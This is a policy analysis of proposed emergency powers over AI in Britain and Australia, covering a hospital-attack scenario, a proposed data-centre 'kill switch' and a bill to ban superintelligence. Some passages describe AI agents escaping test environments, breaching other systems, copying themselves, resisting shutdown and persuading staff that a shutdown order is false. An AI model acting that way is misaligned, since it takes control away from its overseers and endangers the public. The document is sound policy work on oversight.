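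The American export order of June 2026 shows how a restriction can go wrong. US officials had raised concerns about the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models in informal talks. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the Commerce Department then reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and the company withdrew the models worldwide. The US government had the power it needed but improvised its use. A British power to restrict models would therefore need published criteria and a rehearsed procedure, or ministers might use it just as clumsily.

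AI companies would also have to report serious incidents to the government so that it could respond quickly. ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system* describes CLTR's earlier call for a wider reporting system.

Officials would hold regular exercises with the leading AI companies. The companies' presence matters because officials who rehearse alone won't learn whether a developer would answer a call on a Sunday, or whether its lawyers think a British order binds the company. Exercises are probably the cheapest of the 34 items, judging by CLTR's costings of 2021. Some work of this sort was already under way in government. Peter Wallich, interviewed in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, had helped to prepare the state for advanced AI as a senior risk adviser at the AI Security Institute.

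Alongside the bill, CLTR wants the government to publish a national AI Security Strategy, again on the biological model, to make its approach to AI risks complete and accountable. A statute can put duties on companies, but it is poorly suited to deciding which department leads when an attack is at once a health emergency, a technology problem and a security threat. Publishing the strategy would also let Parliament ask a year later which parts the government has carried out.

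TIME presented the package as an alternative to the European Union's AI Act, which focuses on regulating individual models and has drawn scorn from Silicon Valley and Washington. Britain wants American investment and good relations with the Trump administration, so a plan that prepares for the consequences of AI models without regulating them has obvious political appeal. Shaffer Shane acknowledged to the magazine that emergency preparedness means accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want".

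The contrast with Europe is overdrawn, because prevention is one of CLTR's four objectives and a duty on developers to manage known threats would be a form of model regulation, however light. A critic of the AI companies could still call the framework a surrender, in which the state accepts the danger and prepares to deal with the consequences. It matters how much the developers' duties require, because if they require little, more incidents will reach the point where ministers have only drastic options left.

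### What ministers can already order

Shaffer Shane told TIME that laws written 20 or 50 years ago were never intended for this kind of technology. He imagined ministers in a crisis who need action within hours but pull levers that are "not really attached to anything". The 20-year-old law is presumably the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which is stronger than his description suggests.

One part of the Act requires local bodies such as councils, fire brigades and hospital trusts to assess risks, write emergency plans and warn the public. Another part lets the government make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws that take effect before Parliament has voted on them. The monarch normally makes them on ministers' advice. If that would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make them alone.

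The Act defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment somewhere in the UK, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes death, injury, and disruption to health services, transport, communications or supplies of water, energy, food and money. To make emergency regulations, ministers must be satisfied that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, that the regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it, and that the need is urgent. Existing law must also be too slow or possibly too weak for the purpose.

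Once those conditions hold, the regulations can do nearly anything an Act of Parliament could do. Ministers can confiscate or destroy property, prohibit activities and create new offences. They can't conscript anyone, ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act, and each measure must be proportionate to the emergency. The regulations last at most 30 days, and lapse sooner if either House of Parliament fails to approve them within seven days of receiving them.

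A minister could therefore, in principle, order a data centre in Slough to disconnect a customer, or order a developer's London office to hand over its logs. The claim that the government lacks the power to intervene in a crisis is wrong if taken literally. It is much more convincing as a claim about when the government can use its powers, how quickly it can do so, and how far those powers extend.

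The weakest point is the period before a crisis. A stolen model, or a test result suggesting that a system can help to build a pathogen, is probably not yet an emergency that is "about to occur", but information from the developer would be most useful at that stage. The Act gives ministers no powers to pursue CLTR's objective of anticipation, and creative drafting could not supply them.

The Act would be hard to use quickly because it is general. Unless officials keep a draft ready, government lawyers would have to define an AI company, a model and a restriction for the first time during the attack. Ministers have also been very reluctant to use these powers. No government made emergency regulations under the Act in its first 20 years, even for Covid-19, when ministers relied on the 1984 public health law and hurried a new coronavirus act through Parliament. A narrower power, written for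 AI and debated before an emergency, would probably be easier for a minister to use and harder to abuse.

New legislation would only partly overcome the limits on the government's reach. Emergency regulations can't create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison, which is a small threat to a company whose executives live in California. A permanent act could set larger penalties and apply to any developer with British customers, but the government would still depend on the developer wanting to keep doing business in Britain. Google DeepMind is easier to reach than most because its headquarters are in London. In June 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel made a related complaint when he argued for an amendment that would let the government "pull the plug" on data centres (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

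### An attack on hospitals, hour by hour

Britain has already had an emergency of this kind, though AI had no known role in it. In June 2024 criminals locked the computers of Synnovis, a company that ran blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments, and type O blood ran short because staff could no longer match patients' blood quickly.

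Suppose a similar attack begins at 2 a.m. on a Sunday in summer, and an AI agent carries out most of it. Someone used a stolen bank card to rent the agent from an American developer. The times below are guesses, meant to show where each set of rules would matter.

Under the present rules, the night would go as follows. By three o'clock, staff lose their test results and start writing on paper. A manager rings the NHS's cyber security team and the National Cyber Security Centre, the public body that helps victims of serious attacks. Regulations from 2018 give an essential service up to 72 hours to notify its regulator, so the manager calls this early mostly out of good habit rather than to meet a legal deadline. By six, ambulances are taking patients elsewhere. Around eight, ministers and officials meet in COBR, the government's crisis committee, with the health department in the lead.

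Around 10 a.m., analysts begin to suspect that the intruder is an AI agent, because it is working through dozens of systems at once without pausing. They can't confirm this because the evidence is in the developer's logs in California, where it is 2 a.m.

So the officials ask the developer for help. The AI Security Institute has the contacts. According to Westminster Brief, a minister described it in the Commons as one of the few laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies. If the developer's duty engineer answers and agrees to help, the company could close the account within hours, and new legislation would have made no difference.

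If the company's lawyers insist on a formal order, the response could be too slow. Police could apply to a court for an order under a 2019 act on evidence held overseas, but a company normally has seven days to comply. Ministers could instead make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, since an attack that disrupts health services clearly fits its definition of an emergency. Lawyers would spend the afternoon drafting the regulations, and a minister might sign them that evening. By then the agent may have finished, and the company could still argue that the regulations didn't bind it.

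If CLTR's proposals were in force, the scenario might begin before two o'clock. The developer would notice its own agent probing hospital networks and, because it must report serious incidents, call a number that its staff have used in exercises. An early call depends on the developer's monitoring, and officials would be unwise to count on one given OpenAI's late disclosures.

Without that call, the first eight hours go much as before. But at ten, officials issue an information order in a form that the company's lawyers have already seen. By eleven they know which account the attacker is using and which hospitals the agent has been told to try next, so those hospitals can disconnect their systems in time. By noon a minister has directed the company to close the account and any others linked to it.

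If the attacker keeps opening new accounts, ministers have to consider restricting the model. A restriction that covered only Britain would not affect an attacker in another country, but it would cut off British hospitals and security firms that use the same model. A worldwide restriction would be more effective, but the British government would be asking an American company to switch off a product for its American customers.

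On these guesses, the proposals save perhaps half a day if the company is uncooperative and very little if it helps. They save nothing if the attacker has downloaded an open model and runs it on private machines, because there is no account to close or company to direct. Much would then depend on whether the hospitals had kept clean backups and practised working on paper. A water company would likewise need enough engineers who can still run its pumps and valves by hand. CLTR's call to test the readiness of the whole of society is therefore at least as important as the emergency powers that drew most of the attention.

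### What Covid-19 showed about plans

CLTR cites the pandemic to argue that governments must prepare for unlikely events with very large effects. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its first report, on preparedness, in July 2024. Its findings support that argument, but they also pose a problem for proposals for new strategy documents.

Britain's pandemic plan dated from 2011 and assumed influenza. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. She found that the strategy was outdated and too rigid to adapt, and that the government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. The strategy had assumed that the disease could not be stopped, so it concentrated on coping with the effects and gave too little thought to preventing the spread. As a result, the system for testing people and tracing their contacts was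 far too small. Hallett also criticised the number of committees and agencies involved, which made it hard to tell who was responsible for what.

In 2016 the government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and learned that its plans could not cope with a severe one. In Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise that year about a coronavirus, participants discussed quarantine and contact tracing. Officials had not carried out many of the recommendations from the two exercises when Covid-19 arrived, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

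It is encouraging for CLTR that the exercises found real weaknesses years in advance, and a government that had acted on them would have been better off in 2020. But a government can have a plan and a programme of exercises and still be very poorly prepared, and these may even make preparation worse by reassuring ministers. An AI plan could easily repeat the influenza mistake. Cyber attacks are the best-understood AI danger, so officials will be tempted to write the whole plan around them, and could then face an emergency that begins with a mislabelled order for DNA or the sudden failure of a supplier.

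The UK's Biological Security Strategy, which Shaffer Shane used as a model, is a reasonable template but is also unproven. The government rewrote it after the COVID-19 pandemic, and the new version has not yet been tested in another pandemic.

Hallett's recommendations suggest what CLTR's framework would need to avoid the same outcome. She asked for simpler lines of responsibility, a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years with published findings, outside "red teams" to challenge official thinking, and an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness and check progress. The exercises in CLTR's plan correspond to the second of these. Without something like the independent body, nobody outside government would know whether lessons from an AI exercise were still unfunded.

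Smaller emergencies have revealed similar problems with coordination. An MP opening a Commons debate in June 2026 described how thousands of homes in one constituency lost power in Storm Éowyn the previous year, many for several days (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 2nd June 2026*, 2026). The MP said that energy companies, councils and emergency services had worked tirelessly, but that residents received inconsistent information and did not know where to turn. If that can happen in a storm, which forecasters can predict, a plan for AI emergencies should probably give as much attention to who tells the public what as to ministers' powers.

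### The missing AI bill

CLTR intended most of its proposals for an AI bill that does not exist. On 26 July 2024, three weeks after Labour took office, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the government remained committed to AI legislation. In September 2025, *The stakes are too high*, an opinion article in PoliticsHome, urged his successor, Liz Kendall, to deliver it. When Gevao summarised CLTR's report, the government had still not announced the bill's scope, its contents or a date for consulting on it.

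The government published its general plan for emergencies, the Resilience Action Plan, in July 2025, before CLTR's report. The plan covers all hazards, and its aims include measuring the country's resilience and getting the whole of society to prepare. Its scope is broad enough to include much of the preparation for AI emergencies, but a general plan can't give the government powers over AI companies. The 2023 National Risk Register, the public version of the government's list of dangers, had classed AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, one that builds up slowly, while noting that it could also have acute effects. This description fits gradual job losses better than a sudden attack.

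Ministers have answered questions about preparedness largely by pointing to the AI Security Institute. In February 2026 CLTR published two more pieces of work, listed in Longterm Wiki's *AI*, one on how the government could manage the risk of loss of control and the other on a prototype "observatory" for detecting real incidents. Later that month a parliamentarian asked what mechanisms coordinated preparedness for loss of control across government. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, wrote in a 5 March reply, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that many experts took the possibility seriously, and then discussed the institute's research. Such research belongs to anticipation, and a hospital manager or cabinet minister couldn't learn from it who is in charge.

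### Burnham's government and the November attack

Shortly before Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026, Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* found that he and his team were not ignoring AI but did not see it as a priority in itself. Burnham nevertheless made Narayan minister for AI, with a right to attend cabinet. Hyphen's *Artificial intelligence needs to be one of Burnham’s biggest priorities* (2026) reported that Narayan rejected "tech boosterism" and promised regulation and other measures against "material risks" to jobs and national security. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that by October the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

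In late November somebody attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Burnham, the prime minister, told a committee of MPs on 30 November that there was evidence AI had assisted the attack. The evidence was indirect, based on the speed and nature of the attack, and investigators were still at work. Officials in the hospital example would face the same uncertainty at ten o'clock, but here it had lasted for days.

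In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced a new cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and an urgent investigation into the attack. The department will hold an expert-led review to find lessons for the rest of government, and the cabinet secretary will commission a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. A National Cyber Action Plan is due on 9 December.

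The cabinet committee partly provides the clear leadership that CLTR wanted from a national strategy. A committee that meets regularly under the prime minister could also decide in advance who does what in an emergency, although its stated purpose is the broader one of seizing the opportunities of AI while managing it safely.

The government promised to pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill toughens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In the hospital example, the formal report would be due on the first day instead of the third. But this duty falls on the organisations that are attacked, while CLTR wants a duty on the companies whose models may have been used in the attack, which hold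 different information. The bill's new rules may not cover a department like Work and Pensions, and the government will table an amendment that commits it to reviewing whether they should.

Burnham's announcement did not include an AI bill or the powers to obtain information from developers, direct them and restrict their models. He spoke by telephone to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday before his appearance, planned a call to the head of OpenAI, and asked the companies to be transparent and responsible. The offer of independent testing by the AI Security Institute is also voluntary. A prime minister can usually reach a chief executive by phone, an advantage over a hospital manager, but the government still depends on the companies' goodwill, as Shaffer Shane found it did in 2025.

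The strongest commitments are international. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which people keep control of AI systems, independent experts check how developers manage risks, and developers report incidents quickly. He has good reason to involve other countries, since Britain alone has little power over most developers. But the summit is not until November 2027, and a compact would not prevent Parliament from legislating sooner. The AI Security Institute's experts warned Burnham, in a letter he had the Institute publish, that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. This warning is a reason to have emergency arrangements ready before the negotiations end.

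Advice to the public has been more immediate. On 2 December Narayan suggested that people open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). This is sensible for those who can do it, and a small example of the whole-of-society preparation that CLTR recommends. It helps people who depend on a single benefit payment least, because a second account is no use if the department can't send the money.

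The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how ministers and civil servants work, published a commentary the same month titled *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*. The title emphasises the state's own readiness, as CLTR had done 14 months earlier. A useful early test for Burnham would be to have his new committee rehearse the attack on Work and Pensions with the AI companies taking part. He could do that before Christmas, without waiting for a bill.

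## United Kingdom: the proposed power to shut down AI systems and data centres

In June 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a power more drastic than anything in the CLTR plan. His New Clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have let ministers switch off an AI system, or the whole data centre that runs it, in an emergency. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, backed the clause. Sobel called it a "kill switch", and Computer Weekly used the same term in *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The Commons passed the bill without the clause.

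The bill covers cyber security in general. It updates the UK's only cross-sector cyber rules, which date from 2018, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It extends those rules to data centres and managed IT providers, lets regulators designate critical suppliers, and lets ministers give directions to regulated organisations when national security is at risk. Ministers left out retail, food and local councils, arguing that the rules should cover only services whose failure could threaten lives and which have few substitutes. At the bill's last main Commons stage, MPs proposed nearly twenty new clauses, many of which would have widened its scope.

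### What a minister could switch off, and when

Under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, regulations "may" give a secretary of state, probably the technology secretary, the power to direct a shutdown. The clause would not itself create this power, so a government that disliked the idea could choose not to make the regulations.

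Before ordering a shutdown, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things: that the security or operation of a network covered by the bill has been compromised; that an AI system caused or contributed to this, whether or not it was acting on its own; and that the compromise poses a "catastrophic risk". This means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

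That threshold is lower than its name suggests. Sobel told the Commons that it matched the high-impact level in the National Risk Register, but the clause doesn't mention the register or set a minimum for deaths or damage. His example was the attack on Synnovis, the London blood-testing company, which he said cost at least £32.7 million. If an AI system had contributed to that attack, a minister could plausibly have called it large-scale disruption to an essential service.

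In another respect the clause is too narrow. It covers only AI systems that a data centre has made available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to organisations that provide essential services. This excludes models still in training, as well as a criminal gang's private copy of an open model running on rented British servers. In a debate on 2 June, published by Parallel Parliament, Sobel said that the power would cover both AI-driven cyber attacks and the development of superintelligent AI in UK data centres. On a plain reading, it would not cover such development until the developer released the system, and it would not cover some of the attacks. A small change to the definition would fix this.

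### Drills, penalties and the High Court

The regulations would have to require operators of data centres that train or run AI to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, maintain a secure line to the minister, and hold regular exercises to check that they could receive an order and carry it out safely. The clause leaves the frequency of these exercises to the regulations. After a shutdown, operators would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

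The exercises may be the most useful part of the proposal. Data centres are designed to run continuously, so their staff may have no practice in shutting them down. Even if no minister ever ordered a shutdown, a drill would show staff how long a safe one takes, which customers they must warn, and whether they can isolate one AI system without cutting power to the rest of the building.

An operator who failed in these duties would commit an offence. The regulations could allow officials to close the premises or turn off the systems themselves if they reasonably believed that someone had committed the offence or might be about to. On a literal reading, a missed exercise would be enough, because these powers don't expressly depend on an emergency.

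Sobel told MPs that any operator served with a direction would have an immediate right to apply to the High Court, but the clause gives that right only when officials have used the enforcement powers. The court could then confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add others, or order compensation. An operator that obeyed the minister straight away would have to seek an ordinary judicial review instead. The difference is presumably a drafting mistake, but it would favour companies that refused to comply.

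Parliament would receive a report on the direction and the reasons for it within seven days. Each House would then hold a debate as soon as practicable, but neither would vote. Unlike the Civil Contingencies Act, the clause sets no time limit.

### The Commons debate

Eleven other MPs signed the clause. Seven were Labour, including John McDonnell, from the left of the party, and two were Conservatives, George Freeman and Sir Desmond Swayne. The others were Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and the independent Iqbal Mohamed. The signatories were politically diverse for such a small group, but this doesn't show how many MPs would have voted for the clause.

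The Commons debated it on 16 June, four days after the American export order to Anthropic. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records Sobel arguing that someone who puts national security and the public interest first should decide whether to close a data centre. He expected the costs to be small, because only "a handful" of data centres would need new equipment and some already had it. His fellow Labour MP Melanie Ward argued that the American order showed how seriously even a government reluctant to regulate took the danger. Another Labour MP, Luke Myer, also supported last-resort powers.

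Narayan replied for the government that the bill already gave ministers a suitable power. They could direct a regulated organisation, for instance to stop using an AI model and isolate it, if an actual or threatened compromise of its network created a risk to national security. He called these powers a backstop and said they were designed to be proportionate, because regulated organisations need stability and ministers must be accountable. He shared the MPs' concerns and encouraged them to work with the government on a wider range of measures. At Sobel's request, he agreed to meet Sobel and Ward.

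Narayan's power would be enough in many emergencies. It also has an advantage over New Clause 12, because a minister could use it against a threatened compromise. It would work less well against an AI system that attacks one place from another. If a model in a Slough data centre attacked hospitals in Leeds, the hospitals' networks would be compromised, but the data centre's network might be working normally. A minister could tell the hospitals to protect themselves but might have no clear power to make the data centre switch off the model. New Clause 12 would provide that power, provided the model was widely available.

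Sobel did not push the clause to a vote. The Commons voted on three other amendments that day and rejected them all, including one for a strategy on reliance on foreign technology, which lost by 255 votes to 77. It then passed the bill without a vote.

### The House of Lords

The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones took up the idea in the Lords with an amendment that would give ministers emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres. He called this a "vital safety net" against a runaway system, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had admitted that AI agents had escaped test environments and breached other companies' systems, which made his example less hypothetical than a year earlier.

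Other amendments concerned whether AI companies should have duties under the bill at all. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, and Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the bill regulates. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) describes this as a way to find out whether the existing definition includes generative AI models. Clement-Jones also wanted the AI Security Institute to have powers of inspection and enforcement.

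Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the government minister, argued in committee against bringing AI vendors within the bill, saying that it was neutral between technologies. Narayan had made a similar argument in June, when MPs wanted the bill to mention Chinese-made communications parts. He said the government preferred to look for points where a single failure could bring down a whole system, whatever the technology. This approach has some merit, because a law that names today's products soon becomes outdated. But the rules already name search engines and cloud computing, so adding AI services would hardly break with past practice.

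Lloyd's second argument was that regulating developers would not stop hostile users. This is true of a criminal who has downloaded a model, but much less true of one whose account the developer can close. She also said that the AI Security Institute already tests models. In May, Narayan had given MPs the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which the institute worked on before deployment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). But testing a model before release doesn't give anyone a way to stop it if it causes trouble afterwards.

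These reasons for keeping AI companies out of the bill's everyday rules have little bearing on a shutdown power. The point about hostile users arguably supports one. If duties on developers can't stop a determined attacker, ministers may need to act on the machines the attacker is using. Narayan gave the government's direct reply on shutdowns in June, saying that the bill's existing directions would be enough.

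Since then the government has tried to strengthen those directions. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), dated 4 September, includes many proposals from Lloyd. Under these, ministers could give directions to organisations outside the ordinary cyber rules if they carried out activities essential to the economy or daily life, or supplied something those activities depended on. To deal with risks from another company's products, a new "vendor-related" direction could forbid an organisation from using a service or require it to disable one, even if the supplier was abroad.

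The wording does not mention AI, but AI models seem to fit it easily. If officials concluded that a foreign model was leaking secrets, a minister could order power companies to stop using it. The direction would have to be necessary and proportionate, and ministers would normally consult the vendor and publish a notice. Ministers would first have to specify in regulations which organisations could receive such directions. In urgent cases the regulations could take effect at once but would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. These directions would protect organisations that depend on a dangerous model, but would not stop the model from attacking them.

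The bill was still before Parliament in early December, and Burnham's response to the November attack did not include a shutdown power.

### Models abroad

Like the powers that CLTR wants, a shutdown order would have little reach abroad. Closing a data centre in London would not stop an attacker who used one in Virginia. Even a model that runs in London may have copies elsewhere. To keep services reliable, a cloud company may also automatically move work to another site when one fails, which could make it harder for a minister to shut a system down.

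Sobel replied that Britain should use the control it has. He said that Greater London is Europe's largest data centre market and that the government can regulate data centres on British soil. Ward described a kill switch as a form of "sovereign control". Their argument will become stronger as companies build more AI data centres in Britain. For now, it supports a power that would address only part of the problem, which is still better than having none.

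Mark Boost, chief executive of the UK cloud company Civo, welcomed the Lords proposal but told ITPro that it solved only half the problem, because foreign governments and technology companies already had an effective kill switch over British infrastructure. He wanted the government to buy more British technology. Civo sells such technology, but the American order in June showed that the danger was real. ITPro also cited a survey by Proton in which 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services.

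### Harm to hospitals and banks

Shutting down a large data centre could cause the kind of disruption that the clause is meant to prevent, because a building that hosts a dangerous model might also host hospital records or a bank's payment system. The government says that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation". According to MPs' figures in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Amazon and Microsoft together have an estimated 70% to 80% of the public cloud market, and about 55% of central government organisations have more than 60% of their systems in the cloud, mostly with two American providers.

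Ward told MPs that the clause included proportionality, but nothing in the text requires a direction to be proportionate or the minister to try a milder measure first. The minister would not have to ask the health service or the Bank of England what else a shutdown would disrupt. A court might expect some of this anyway, but writing it into the law would be safer.

Supporters can reasonably reply that the minister could switch off one AI system and leave the building running. Sobel also pointed out that AI data centres are a distinct type built for high-performance computing, and closing one might affect few hospitals. But the clause is not limited to such centres. Its definition of an AI system would include a shop's product recommendations or a bank's fraud filter, so the duties could cover most large UK data centres. If so, Sobel's estimate of a handful of sites is much too low. The regulations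 could exempt ordinary sites, and exercises would help officials learn which sites are safe to close.

### Abuse and sabotage

A government could also misuse the power. Many social networks use AI to choose what people see, and they easily meet the test of being available to a substantial number of people. A minister who believed that such a system was helping to cause a security emergency during riots could order it shut down for as long as the emergency seemed to last. The minister would need evidence of a compromised network, which rules out the most blatant abuses. But the minister alone would decide, and any debate or court hearing would come after the shutdown.

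Sobel and Ward relied on the high threshold, the High Court and the reports to Parliament to prevent this. Sobel added that the Civil Contingencies Act already gave ministers strong powers to intervene in extreme cases. Some of his safeguards are weaker in the text than in his speech, but they would be easy to strengthen. For example, a direction could expire after a few days unless Parliament renewed it, and any operator that received one could have the right to a rapid hearing.

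Sabotage of the shutdown system may be the harder problem. In the same debate, several MPs warned that China might use hidden switches to turn off imported buses and communications parts remotely. A British system for turning off data centres would interest the same attackers. The clause requires secure communications, but the safest arrangement would probably be a verified telephone call to trained staff, who then shut the machines down by hand. This would take longer than a remote shutdown from Whitehall, but an intruder in the government's network could not shut down the data centres alone.

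### ControlAI's bill to prohibit superintelligence

New Clause 12 would let companies develop superintelligence but give ministers a way to intervene if something went wrong. ControlAI's larger proposal is to ban superintelligence development. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it could defeat, evade or sideline the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police.

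Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft relies on three kinds of warning sign. It would require monitoring of computing power and restrict four skills when an AI system can use them with little human direction: hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, obtaining money on a large scale, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. It would also ban automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing better ones without a person approving each main stage.

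Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed superintelligence, or helped to, could go to prison for life. So could anyone who intentionally carried out automated AI research. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order the model destroyed. Good intentions would be no defence. Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who their customers were and how much computing power each one used. Inspectors could enter business premises and test models without the company watching.

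The restrictions on skills could affect a lot of ordinary work. General improvements in a model may also make it better at hacking, and under the draft a material improvement in hacking creates a presumption of substantial risk. Developers could defend themselves by showing they had taken proper precautions, such as filtering their training data. Cyber defenders are in a more difficult position, because a firm might train an AI system to break into a hospital's network, with permission, to find the weak points. Read strictly, the draft could make it a crime to run a project designed to improve that ability, even for a government agency, because the main prohibitions also bind the Crown. ControlAI would need to add an exemption for authorised testing, or the ban would hinder the defences that Britain needs against today's attacks.

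The draft would also give the home secretary an emergency power to order a developer to stop an activity when one of the listed skills in its system was approaching a level that threatened national security. The home secretary could use this power even if nothing had gone wrong and the developer had broken no rules. An order could last six months, and the home secretary could renew it after explaining the reasons to Parliament. ControlAI's draft is more careful than New Clause 12 because it requires the home secretary to consider proportionality, the effect on lawful business and whether a milder measure would work. But it does not give the developer a specific right to apply to the High Court.

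### Preparing for superintelligence or preventing it

The case for prohibition follows almost directly from ControlAI's definition. If a system can defeat the army and the police, the government can't count on a shutdown order working. The system might have copied itself abroad, or persuaded the data centre's staff that the order was false. Ward told MPs that Britain needs an off switch because superintelligence could act outside human control and in ways people don't understand. A supporter of prohibition could accept her premise but conclude that the switch would come too late.

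Supporters of preparation can reply that Britain does not control whether superintelligence is built. The offences ControlAI proposes would apply only when a substantial part of the work takes place in the UK, so a company could move its research to California and sell the results from there, and the government might lose the cooperation its testing depends on. Preparation would be useful wherever the system was built, and it would also help with cyber attacks by much weaker systems, which are already happening.

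ControlAI's own draft would require the home secretary, within six months of the act's passing, to write plans for the possibility that someone, in Britain or elsewhere, was close to building superintelligence or had built it. The plans would cover the armed forces, intelligence services and police, the continuity of government and essential services, cooperation with allies, and what to tell the public. Officials would rehearse them at least every six months. These planning and exercise requirements are more demanding than those in New Clause 12. They are hard to reconcile with the view that nothing could be done once superintelligence existed, but they make sense if the ban might fail or the first such system might be weaker than feared.

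The two sides disagree more about when the state should step in. If a London laboratory found that its new model could plan and carry out a cyber attack by itself, a government committed to preparation would test the model, warn hospitals and banks, and perhaps allow its release with safeguards. Under ControlAI's bill, the home secretary could stop the project that week, and the people who had set out to give the model this ability might face trial. Stopping the project is safer if the ability is a step towards superintelligence. If it isn't, Britain would lose a useful product and some of its researchers, while laboratories elsewhere carried on.

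To address foreign competition, ControlAI proposes a treaty. Ministers would be legally required to seek a worldwide prohibition and to host or co-host an international meeting of ministers twice a year. This duty could keep the subject on the agenda when a government has other priorities, but it can't make other countries agree. A bill to ban superintelligence is before the US Congress. Until the United States or China adopts a ban, a British one would mainly restrict Google DeepMind and the London offices of other American companies.

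## Australia: the call for a national AI crisis plan

The British proposals mostly concern what ministers may order an AI company to do, while the main Australian proposal starts with the more basic question of who would be in charge. In February 2026, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argued in The Strategist that the government should write a national AI crisis plan (*China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too*, 2026). Four months later, an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website, so the proposal can be checked against a real event.

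Grundy and Sadler define an AI crisis as any threat to national security or public safety in which a frontier AI system is "involved". Their examples include a wave of AI-assisted cyber attacks and a system that manipulates financial markets or copies itself while resisting shutdown. They also include unforeseen failures, such as a flaw in a widely used agent that spreads through connected systems. "Involved" is so broad that an attack by a terrorist who had asked a chatbot for advice would arguably qualify, so a working plan would need a narrower trigger.

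### How Australia decides who is in charge

Australia's states run most of its emergency services. The federal government coordinates and supports them under the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework (AGCMF), whose 2024 version gives each type of hazard a lead minister and a lead agency. The health minister, for example, leads in an epidemic. ANAO's *Auditor-General Report No.5 2024–25* (2024), an audit of the framework, gives the full list. When a crisis involves several departments and industries, officials can convene the National Coordination Mechanism, a meeting of federal and state officials and the companies concerned.

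In a cyber crisis, the minister for cyber security leads, the Department of Home Affairs coordinates, and officials follow the *Australian Cyber Response Plan*. The framework defines a cyber incident as an event that affects the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data, meaning that somebody has read, altered or blocked something they shouldn't have.

When Grundy and Sadler wrote, AI had no entry of its own. The National AI Plan of December 2025 had promised to prepare for AI incidents within the existing framework, and officials were still assessing where AI harms fitted. Grundy and Sadler argued that until officials decided, the government would probably treat any AI emergency as a cyber emergency.

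### The three gaps

Open Forum's reprint of the article, *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, ends by warning of three weaknesses. The first is that Australia would be using frameworks designed for different threats. If a chatbot coaches someone through making a biological weapon, nobody has breached a computer system. Grundy and Sadler say there is also no breach when a model escapes its operator's control and copies itself, because the harm comes from the model's own behaviour.

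Neither example is ideal. Health officials and the police already have plans for a biological attack, and a model that copies itself onto other people's machines would ordinarily be classed as a cyber incident because it has compromised those machines. A stronger example would be a group of trading agents that crash a market using accounts they are entitled to use. The treasury would know about markets and the cyber agencies would find no intruder, but neither would necessarily know whom to contact at the developer.

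The second weakness is that the government has few ties with frontier developers, data centre operators or AI safety researchers, most of whom have never dealt with Australia's emergency system. Officials do know the people who run ports, power stations and banks, through a set of industry forums called the Trusted Information Sharing Network. Grundy and Sadler want officials to meet these companies and researchers before a crisis, so that officials know what each can do and the companies know what the government might ask of them.

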